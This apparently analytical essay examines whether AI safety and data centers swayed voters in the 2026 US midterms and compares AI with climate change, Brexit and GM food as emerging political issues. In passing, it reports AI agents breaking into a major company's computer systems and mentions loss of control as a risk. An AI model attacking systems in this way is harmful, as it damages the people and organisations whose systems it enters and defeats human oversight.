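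TrueDot's two questions about candidates' positions are especially useful because it randomly assigned voters to one or the other. It asked half of the sample directly how much the positions had influenced them. It first gave the other half a chance to say that the positions had not influenced them at all, and the share who reported an influence was 24 points lower in that half. With nearly 1,000 people in each half, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 4 points. OpenAI paid for the poll, so its choice of questions calls for caution, but the funding doesn't explain a gap between randomly chosen halves.

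NBC's 56 percent has the same weakness as TrueDot's first version, since people will call many things a major factor. In the same exit poll, 90 percent said this about government corruption, 89 percent about the cost of living and 74 percent about the war in Iran. An open question has the opposite problem, because it records only the first issue that comes to mind and misses anyone for whom AI came second or third. AI and data centers probably mattered somewhat to many voters but decided very few votes.

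### What the exit polls can show about Ohio

In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted by about five points after running ads that called Husted the face of data centers in the state. CBS News (2026) reported from its Ohio exit poll that people who opposed a data center in their community voted for Brown. Nationally, most opponents of local data centers also backed Democrats, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

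This would have happened even if data centers had changed no votes. In the national exit poll, 87 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. Take 100 voters from each party, all of whom vote for their own side:

opponents of a local data center = 87 + 62 = 149

share of opponents who vote Democratic = 87 / 149 ≈ 58 percent

Most opponents of a local data center vote Democratic because more Democrats than Republicans oppose one. To show that the issue changed votes, researchers would need to know how the same people had voted before or had planned to vote. CBS also found that most Republicans opposed a local data center and that Republicans still voted mostly for their party's candidates, which is consistent with the long rise in party-line voting.

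The size of Brown's win gives some idea of how many people would have had to switch. Each voter who moves from Husted to Brown takes one vote from one side and adds one to the other, so

change in margin = 2 × share of voters who switch

For data centers to account for a five-point margin, 2.5 percent of all voters would have had to switch because of them. Nationally, only 3 percent of voters called data centers their most important issue, and many of them would have voted for a Democrat anyway. Ohio may have been unusual, because it had 21 local ballot measures on data centers and a Senate campaign about them. The issue could have contributed to Brown's victory without fully explaining it.

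### Why votes against data centers say little about AI safety

Voters rejected data centers in almost every local ballot measure, where they did not have to weigh them against anything else. Lundry counted 47 measures in ten states. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73 percent of all votes cast across the 47. Those 46 wins included 33 restrictive measures that passed, some of them only advisory, and 13 proposals to allow a data center that failed. In a narrower count by Mills, the restrictive side won 40 of 41 measures. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quoted, saw little partisan difference in how these areas voted.

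These votes are stronger evidence of what people want than poll answers. But only about 260,000 were cast, compared with more than 100 million in the 2022 midterms, and all of them came from places where someone cared enough to put the question on the ballot.

The reasons for these votes also had little to do with testing AI models. When TrueDot asked voters across the country what worried them about data centers, 23 percent chose higher electricity bills, 15 percent harms from AI, 15 percent strain on the power grid and 13 percent water use. If the 15 percent who chose harms from AI were also typical of the 73 in every 100 voters who chose restrictions, about 11 of those 73 would have been thinking mainly of AI itself. Even they could have meant lost jobs or surveillance rather than the loss of control that safety laws try to prevent.

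Voters are also more opposed to data centers closer to home. In a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, 40 percent supported and 40 percent opposed data centers in the country as a whole, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent in their own town. The risk that a model will help someone build a weapon isn't tied to a place, so the debate over safety rules lacks this source of opposition.

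Voters also supported procedures less than bans. The restrictive side averaged 81 percent in advisory votes on whether people wanted data centers and 78 percent in votes on outright bans. It averaged 51 percent on five measures that only set up a procedure, such as a public vote on large developments. Its only defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75 percent voted against requiring an independent review and a public hearing before the town approved large industrial projects.

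An AI testing law is also a procedural measure, so winning support for it may be harder than a poll suggests. The comparison is loose because the procedural measures never mentioned data centers. Some voters may not have known what those measures were for, which would not be a problem for a proposal with "AI" in its title.

Opposition to data centers is some evidence of unease about AI. Persily argued that broader anxieties about AI affected how people saw data centers, and participants in Cygnal's focus groups wondered whether the centers would be used to spy on them. But people may also support a data center for its jobs or oppose it for its noise, whatever they think of AI. In the Annenberg panel, opposition to local data centers rose sharply while opinion on regulating AI hardly moved.

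### Two AI lobbies and an unfavorable year for Republicans

Both sides of the argument over AI safety regulation spent heavily through super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

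The largest contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Alex Bores, one of the candidates, had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to oppose him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher.

The winner also campaigned on AI safety, so a voter who wanted strict rules could choose either candidate, and Bores's loss was not clearly a defeat for AI safety regulation. The primary did show that spending nearly twice as much as the industry was not enough to elect a candidate. Bores argued that the fight had at least drawn attention to AI, which would be an effect on salience rather than on votes.

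In the general election, Leading the Future's groups spent $4.8 million to support the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, whose ads called Graham "Data Center Darline". Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

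Comparing the networks casts doubt on Public First's claim. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. If voters had been punishing opponents of regulation, Republicans funded by the safety side should have done better. Their losses suggest that being a Republican in a bad year for the party mattered more than who paid for the ads.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that candidates backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. That total reveals little about AI, because it includes the much larger cryptocurrency groups. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, reports that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late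 October. Most of Leading the Future's general election money went to safe seats, so counting its winning candidates would overstate its influence, though counting close losses could understate it.

Newsweek rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). Its article *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost were boosters. That would suggest boosters were more likely to lose only if they were less common among Republicans who kept their seats. If 85 percent of all House Republicans were boosters, 15 picked at random would include about 13 boosters on average.

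### A mandate without issue voting

Politicians use "mandate" to mean either a message from voters about a policy or the authority that winners gain to act on it. The midterm polls contain little sign of a message about AI safety regulation, but winners gain the authority without one. Someone who votes Democratic because of grocery prices helps choose which party runs the committees that can hold hearings on AI and send bills to a vote. Before the election, Lieu had proposed to Democratic leaders that they create a bipartisan committee on AI if they won the House.

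Winners who act on AI will also have public support, even though they did not win because of the issue. Voters in Cygnal's survey ranked AI last among the reasons for their vote. But when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Both answers can be true because people can want a policy without basing their vote on it. However, the question presupposed that Democrats would crack down on some industry, so it probably exaggerated the demand.

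Politicians may respond to what they think voters care about before anyone votes. Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic campaigns whom Mills quoted, noted that the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both became more skeptical of data centers as Election Day approached. Mamo took this as a sign of public pressure, but he had not seen the governors' private polls. He was also wary of treating opposition to data centers as a national mandate, because some areas want the investment.

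A party can lose authority won in this way just as easily. If Democrats lose the House in 2028 over inflation, AI bills could stall without anyone changing their mind about AI.

### Has AI regulation become a Democratic cause?

The parties have moved apart on data centers. Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on Newsweek's scale and Democrats 1.97. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Those wins give Democrats a reason to repeat the campaign and the Republicans who lost a reason to associate limits on AI with their opponents.

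Even this division is incomplete. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) described a Republican candidate for governor of Wisconsin who attacked the Democrat as "data center David Crowley", and a Wyoming Republican who won a House primary after promising to "stop data centers". Because 62 percent of Republican voters oppose a data center in their own community, more Republican politicians may well take the same position.

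In Newsweek's ratings, Republicans and Democrats in Congress had similar average positions on AI safety and regulation. Averages can hide disagreement within a party, and ratings of records and public statements may not predict votes on a bill that Trump opposes. Still, AI testing had sponsors in both parties, so a voter looking to Congress would not have found a clear party line on it.

Jacobson and colleagues' account suggests how this could change. Democrats won by tying data centers to electricity bills and corporate influence, which the parties already argued about. If Democrats present safety laws as another way to restrain big technology companies, Republicans may see a familiar complaint about business and respond as they usually do. Republicans could produce the same division by arguing that every safety requirement helps China. A campaign about AI agents that break into computer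 systems would give both parties fewer familiar arguments to use.

The new majority also has a practical reason to keep Republican partners. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any that pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats can't enact a federal safety law without support from either the president or many Republicans. They could still pass a bill through the House on party lines and campaign on the veto. That would give the public its first clear party fight over AI safety regulation and probably widen the party gap.

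Republican sponsors of AI safety bills make a partisan fight over them harder to start. Hawley will remain in the Senate until at least January 2031, two years after Trump's term ends, and can tell Republican voters that supporting AI safety rules doesn't make them Democrats. It is uncertain whether a few legislators can counter a president's message, since partisans usually hear far more from their leader. But as long as prominent Republicans disagree in public, Republicans who follow their party on AI have to choose which of its politicians to follow.

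## Case histories: climate change, EU membership and genetically modified food

AI has not been a public issue long enough to show how long politicians in the same party can keep disagreeing about it. Three older issues also began without a settled party divide, and their histories span many elections. Americans came to disagree about climate change along party lines. In Britain, EU membership split people into two rival camps that cut across the parties, while genetically modified food alarmed people for a few years and then stopped being a political issue.

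### How an issue becomes a party issue

Edward Carmines and James Stimson developed the best-known theory of this process in *Issue Evolution* (1989), a study of race in American politics. They thought most new issues disappear without much effect. Some fit a dispute the parties already have and extend it. Others, such as the Vietnam War, get intense attention for a time and then fade. Only a few, which they called issue evolutions, cut across the existing dispute and last long enough to change who supports which party.

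In their account, politicians change their positions first. Voters notice that the parties now differ and start to feel differently about them. Some then change party or adopt their party's view, and young people who never knew the old positions gradually replace older voters. On race, the change in Congress began with the 1958 elections, which brought many liberal northern Democrats into the Senate. Goldwater's campaign in 1964 made the new difference between the parties obvious to the public.

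Eric Schickler disputed this order of events in *Racial Realignment* (2016). Outside the South, Democratic voters were already more liberal on race than Republican voters by the mid-1940s, and unions and Black voters were pressing state parties to change long before national leaders changed their positions. If Schickler is right, voters can divide before their leaders do. The 11-point rise in Democrats' support for AI regulation during 2026, when their party had no common plan, could be an early sign of this, though it could also be a reaction to President Trump.

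### The American split over climate change

Climate change entered American national politics in the late 1980s, when support for action was not yet confined to one party. George H. W. Bush, the Republican presidential candidate in 1988, promised to counter the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber, 2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that party became an increasingly important predictor of concern about the environment.

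*The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) uses Gallup's annual polls of about 1,000 adults to track opinion over the second of those decades. The table gives the share of people who thought the effects of global warming had already begun.

| | 2001 | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 60% | 76% | 70% |
| Republicans | 49% | 42% | 29% |
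| All adults | 54% | 61% | 50% |
| Party gap | 11 points | 33 points | 41 points |

Over the whole period, the national figure fell by only 4 points while the party gap almost quadrupled. Republicans accounted for about two-thirds of the widening. But belief fell in both parties between 2008 and 2010, so something also affected the public as a whole, and some researchers suspect the recession. Worry, which is closer to salience than belief is, also changed quickly. The share of people who worried a great deal about warming rose from 26 percent in 2004 to 41 percent in 2007.

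The gap has since grown further. Pew Research Center found in 2022 that 78 percent of Democrats and 23 percent of Republicans considered climate change a major threat to the country. The Democratic share had risen from 58 percent a decade earlier, while the Republican share had hardly changed.

McCright and Dunlap attribute the split to "party sorting", in which activists push the two parties' politicians toward opposing positions and voters then take cues from the politicians they trust. Conservative foundations, think tanks and fossil fuel companies began to dispute climate science in the early 1990s, and Republican leaders in Congress joined them after winning control in the 1994 elections. Yet in 2001 the gap between the parties among the public was only 11 points. A small gap on AI would therefore be weak evidence that no split is coming, because voters may take years to adopt their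 leaders' positions.

More information did not narrow the gap between the parties. The next table combines the nine polls that asked people how well they understood global warming and groups respondents by their answers.

| Share who thought warming had begun | Understood it less than very well | Understood it very well |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 62% | 79% |
| Independents | 51% | 68% |
| Republicans | 44% | 37% |

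People rated their own understanding, and some may have rated it highly because they already held a firm view. Still, greater confidence was associated with opposite beliefs among Democrats and Republicans, as we would expect if people learn about an issue from their own side. Independents who felt well informed were closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

"Sorting" can mean that people change their opinions to match their party or change their party to match their opinions, and polls that draw a new sample each time cannot separate the two. Suppose that 60 of 100 Democrats and 50 of 100 Republicans believe warming has begun. If 20 Republicans who believe it become Democrats, and 20 Democrats who doubt it become Republicans, the shares will be 80 and 30 percent. The gap will have grown from 10 to 50 points without anyone changing their mind about the climate. Party identification is so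 stable in American panel surveys that changes of opinion probably explain more of the real split, but some voters must have switched parties in this way.

*The Unbearable Lightness of Politics* (Antonio and Brulle, 2011) connects the partisan split over climate change to a broader polarization of American politics. Part of the split may therefore come from when the issue arose, and AI has arisen when the parties are even further apart.

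### Did Republicans follow their own leaders?

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that many Republican voters became skeptical of climate change in reaction to Democrats rather than by copying Republican politicians. They combined nearly 200 polls into a measure of climate skepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986, and used software to track which politicians' messages appeared in the news. Skepticism, including among Republicans, followed cues from party leaders, especially Democratic ones.

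Timing alone can't settle the matter, because Democrats had most reason to talk about the climate when they were trying to pass laws or treaties, which was also when industry and Republican politicians fought hardest against them. Merkley and Stecula therefore added an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, so the results may not hold for the whole public.

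The rival explanation is the campaign against climate science. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, Merkley and Stecula reply that there is "relatively little evidence" that the campaign reached or influenced the public directly. But it may have had an indirect influence. McCright and Dunlap describe how journalists gave skeptics equal space for the sake of balance, and politicians could have passed the campaign's claims on to voters it hadn't reached directly.

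The two explanations imply different risks to Republican support for AI safety rules. If voters mainly copy their own leaders, that support is secure as long as Republican leaders don't attack the rules. If voters react against the other party, a prominent Democratic campaign for the rules could reduce Republican support even if Republican leaders stayed silent. Hertz's experiments give reason to doubt the second risk, since partisans in them often moved toward the position of the other party's leader.

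Party leaders influence some beliefs about science more than others. In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) found that conservatives who took in more political news were more skeptical about climate change, but no more skeptical about evolution. Doubts about evolution probably have a separate source in religious belief. Party cues might likewise have little effect on support for AI testing if that support rests on older beliefs about dangerous products.

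### Britain's long agreement on climate, and its end

British party leaders faced the same climate science and agreed for much longer. Labour's Climate Change Act of 2008 set binding limits on emissions, and only a few members of Parliament voted against it. In 2019 a Conservative government tightened the target to net zero by 2050, when the country would remove as much greenhouse gas as it emitted. The House of Commons approved the change without a recorded vote. In 2023 the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, delayed some measures, including the ban on new petrol cars, but kept the target.

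The agreement had ended by 2026. Kemi Badenoch, Sunak's successor as Conservative leader, said in March 2025 that Britain could not reach net zero by 2050, and in October 2025 she promised to repeal the 2008 act. Reform UK, the Conservatives' main rival for right-wing votes, also rejects the target.

The main parties can therefore agree on climate policy, but their agreement ended after seventeen years. Dealignment may have helped to end it, because Conservative voters with weak party ties could easily leave for Reform UK, which gave Conservative leaders a reason to move toward its policies. In this way, unstable votes can unsettle a policy by changing what politicians offer, even if voters' opinions of the policy stay the same.

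### EU membership: an issue that created its own loyalties

Few British voters cared much about the European Union before the 2016 referendum. Only about 2 percent considered it the top issue when David Cameron, the Conservative prime minister, announced the vote, according to LSE's *How Brexit remade Britain's political identities* (2026). *Divided by the Vote* (Hobolt, Leeper and Tilley, 2020) reports that fewer than 10 percent put it among the two most important issues at the 2015 election.

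Most people also did not think of themselves as belonging to a side on EU membership. In a 2005 survey, 15 percent accepted the label "Eurosceptic" when interviewers offered it, compared with 23 percent who accepted "environmentalist". Even the labels "Leave" and "Remain" came from the Electoral Commission, which reworded the referendum question in 2015 to make it easier to understand.

Within about a year of the Brexit referendum, most people had what political scientists call an issue-based identity. They thought of themselves as Remainers or Leavers and felt that they belonged with others on the same side. Hobolt and colleagues measured these identities with nine waves of the British Election Study's panel, each with about 30,000 people, and with separate polls by YouGov and Sky. They asked similar questions about parties for comparison.

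| Measure | Party identity | Brexit identity |
|---|---|---|
| People who had one, September 2017 | 74% | 75% |
| People who gave the same answer in July 2016 and June 2017 | 81% | 87% |
| Average strength of attachment, from 1 to 5 | 2.9 (Conservative), 3.0 (Labour) | 3.4 (both sides) |
| Gap between the two sides' ratings of the economy, from 1 to 5 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

The last row holds the other identity constant, so Leavers had a more positive view of the economy than Remainers who identified with the same party. The 87 percent may be slightly too high, because people on the panel had to say which side they felt "closer to", which is easier than saying whether they thought of themselves as Leavers or Remainers.

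Brexit identities also affected choices that had little to do with Europe. In one experiment, people chose between invented candidates to run the BBC, the national broadcaster. Labour-supporting Remainers picked Leave-backing candidates less than 40 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

Many people held these loyalties alongside a party identity rather than in place of one. If 74 percent of people had a party identity and 75 percent had a Brexit identity, at least 49 percent (74 + 75 − 100) had both. But Brexit and party identities often did not match. In January 2018 only 35 percent of Leavers were Conservatives, and only 36 percent of Remainers identified with Labour.

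Brexit identities lasted after the issue lost its urgency. In 2017, 75 percent of people had one, and 60 percent still did in 2025, according to figures from Hobolt and Tilley's 2026 book *Tribal Politics* cited in *Book review* (Grey, 2026). The Remain share stayed at about 37 percent, while the Leave share fell from about 37 to 23 percent, mostly after 2020. *Ten years on from the referendum, Britain is still divided by Brexit* (Hobolt, 2026) reports that few people have switched sides. Many former Leavers seem to have dropped the label without becoming Remainers, and party choice in 2024 still tended to follow the old divide.

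This history shows that people's opinions can become stable without a party to steady them. Party ties were weak, the parties gave confused signals, and until recently most voters had cared little about the issue, yet voters' positions on it became at least as stable as their party identities.

Hobolt and Tilley name three conditions for an issue to have this effect. People must care about it and disagree strongly ("contestation"). They must commit themselves to a side, as a referendum makes them do ("expression"). And the issue must cut across existing loyalties, or the parties will absorb it ("alignment"). Grey objects that the first condition is partly circular. If two groups are already in strong conflict over an issue, their members already have something close to an identity, so the conflict cannot fully explain its origin. Grey also thinks Hobolt and Tilley pay too little attention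 to what people were arguing about.

AI safety regulation meets only the condition about alignment. Americans who want more regulation far outnumber those who want less, so two large camps are unlikely to form. No national vote has made people choose a side either, and the local votes that did were on a different policy, data centers. A choice between slowing AI down and racing China would split the public more evenly and might produce two large camps.

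### Genetically modified food: attention fell and opposition softened

Genetically modified food comes from plants or animals whose genes scientists have altered directly. It reached British shops in the mid-1990s, and public alarm peaked in 1999. Ipsos' *GM Food* uses polls by MORI, now part of Ipsos, to show what happened to public opinion.

| | Dec 1996 | June 1998 | Feb 2003 | June 2003 | July–Sept 2003 |
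|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 31% | 22% | 14% | 14% | 13% |
| Neither | 16% | 15% | 25% | 33% | 39% |
| Oppose | 50% | 58% | 56% | 46% | 36% |
| Don't know or no answer | 3% | 5% | 5% | 7% | 11% |

Greenpeace and GeneWatch, which campaigned on the issue, commissioned the first two polls, and these used different wording. The safest comparison is between February and June 2003, when MORI put the same question to about 2,000 people each time in the same regular survey. Opposition fell by 10 points, and sampling error would explain only about 3 of them. The further drop that summer is less certain because people in the last survey had already answered several other questions about GM food.

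Support for genetically modified food stayed at 13 or 14 percent throughout 2003, so opponents did not become supporters. Instead, more people said they neither supported nor opposed it, or had no answer. Many seem to have stopped holding a definite view when they heard less about the subject, though a government-sponsored public debate that summer may have made some people less sure.

Attention had begun to fade earlier. According to the trade news site Just Food, the share who considered GM the most worrying food issue rose from 36 percent in 1998 to 47 percent in 1999. Just Food's *UK consumer concern over food safety declines* reports that, on a different measure, the share concerned about GM food fell from 43 percent in 2000 to 36 percent in 2002. These figures overstate how much people thought about it. When interviewers asked 3,120 people in autumn 2001 about their worries without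 listing any, only 5 percent mentioned GM, according to The Grocer's *FSA says GM concern is fading*.

Both salience and opposition therefore declined, salience first. Results from other surveys are broadly consistent with this. *Climate change for biotechnology?* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2003) found that British optimism about biotechnology fell through the 1990s and that opposition to its use in food and farming eased after 1999. Times Higher Education's *Good and bad crops* reported London School of Economics research that found opinion on GM food split 50/50 in 2003, with three in four people open to persuasion. MORI found nearly three opponents for every supporter that summer, but it offered a neutral option, which 39 percent chose, and this may account for much of the difference.

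Later polls show no steady recovery in support. The share who agreed that Britain should encourage GM food was 46 percent in 2002, 35 percent in 2005, 44 percent in 2010 and 27 percent in 2012. These figures come from a comment by the Soil Association, which promotes organic farming, quoted in GMWatch's *Should the UK now embrace GM food?*. Meanwhile, the share unconcerned about GM food rose from 17 to 25 percent in about a decade, according to Farmers Weekly's *Public fears over GM foods softening, survey shows*. Evidently, people could become less worried about GM food without wanting more of it. Rowe and Watermeyer, in *A review of research on public attitudes to Genetically Modified foods*, conclude that some opposition has lasted for at least 20 years, but that too few studies have tracked it to support firm claims about trends.

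Of the three cases, GM food shows the largest swings in opinion and comes closest to what the dealignment argument predicts for AI. But party ties do not obviously explain the swings. Tony Blair's Labour government was sympathetic to the technology, and the Conservative leader, William Hague, called for a delay in growing GM crops, but neither party made the issue a lasting cause, so even committed partisans had no clear party line to follow. Rowe and Watermeyer found no convincing link between people's political values and their views on GM food.

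Restrictions on GM food lasted longer than the public's alarm about it. In 1998 the biotechnology industry agreed not to grow GM crops commercially in Britain until the government had tested their effects on wildlife. The European Union stopped approving new GM products for about five years and then introduced strict rules on labeling and tracing them. British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own brands. Companies never grew GM crops commercially in Britain, although the government accepted one type of maize in principle in 2004.

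Low public attention later made it easier to loosen the rules. A 2023 law relaxed them in England for gene-edited plants and animals whose genetic changes could also have arisen through traditional breeding, and it caused far less argument than there had been in 1999. By 2024–25, people worried most about food prices and ultra-processed products, according to the Food Standards Agency. Legislators might similarly pass an AI testing law during a period of alarm, keep it for years, and then weaken it when few voters are paying attention.

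### How AI compares

| | US climate change | EU membership | GM food in Britain | AI safety regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible personal effects | Few at first | Few before 2016, apart from immigration | Food in every shop, but no visible harm | Many from AI itself, few from the dangers that safety laws address |
| Organized interests | Fossil fuel companies against environmental groups | Rival campaigns led by politicians | Biotechnology companies against environmental groups | AI companies and donors on both sides |
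| Fit with existing party disputes | Close | Poor | Poor | Partial |
| Speed of change | Slow | Sudden, after the vote | Fast, then almost none | Very fast |

AI is most like climate change in that both involve organized interests and an old argument about regulating business. A Republican who dislikes limits on power plants can easily object to limits on AI developers for the same reason. But fossil fuel companies mostly opposed climate laws, while Anthropic has paid for campaigns in favor of AI safeguards. Republican politicians can therefore support safety rules and still have the support of part of the industry.

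GM food is closer to AI in how it affects people personally. People encounter both every day, but the dangers that worry them are hard to see. But AI is harder to avoid. British shoppers could avoid GM food, and it soon almost disappeared from the shelves, so they had little reason to keep thinking about it. GM food also never had an accident like those that shifted public opinion on nuclear power, whereas AI agents have already broken into a major company's systems.

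AI has changed faster than any of the older issues. The question of whether Britain should belong to the EU meant roughly the same thing in 2015 and 2017. But someone who wanted AI regulated in 2023 may have been thinking of chatbots that invented facts, and in 2026 may be thinking of agents that attack computers. That person may give the same answer for different reasons, or may reasonably change it because the technology is different.

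Parties can also divide faster now than they did over climate change. Before 2024, Democrats and Republicans had similar views of Tesla's cars. According to research described by PoliticsHome, their opinions of the cars' quality and reputation diverged after Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, allied himself with Donald Trump, even though the cars had not changed. Opinions of a brand are easier to change than opinions of a law, but the example suggests that an AI company's alliance with a president could divide the public within months.

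### The risk of learning from famous cases

Climate change and Brexit are familiar because they divided people so deeply. Researchers who study only such issues will find features that they share and may mistake them for causes. Suppose that 100 new issues start without a party divide and that 10 of them later split the parties. An industry fought against regulation in 8 of those 10 cases, which makes industry opposition look decisive. But suppose that industries also fought regulation in 72 of the 90 cases where no split followed. Then

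chance of a split with industry opposition = 8 / (8 + 72) = 10 percent

chance of a split without it = 2 / (2 + 18) = 10 percent

Only the 90 forgotten cases could show that industry opposition made no difference. Famous case histories are biased toward issues that people fought over, because other issues rarely leave a long series of polls. GM food helps to correct this bias because it never became a party issue, but it was famous too.

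Like climate change, the thinning of the ozone layer was a technical problem in the atmosphere that scientists discovered and industry at first disputed. Yet Ronald Reagan, a Republican president, supported the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals responsible, and the Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0. Companies could replace those chemicals far more cheaply than the world could replace fossil fuels. Whether the parties divide may therefore depend more on the cost of a solution than on how technical the problem is. On that reasoning, a law that only required testing would be less likely to divide them than one that stopped companies from building more powerful models.
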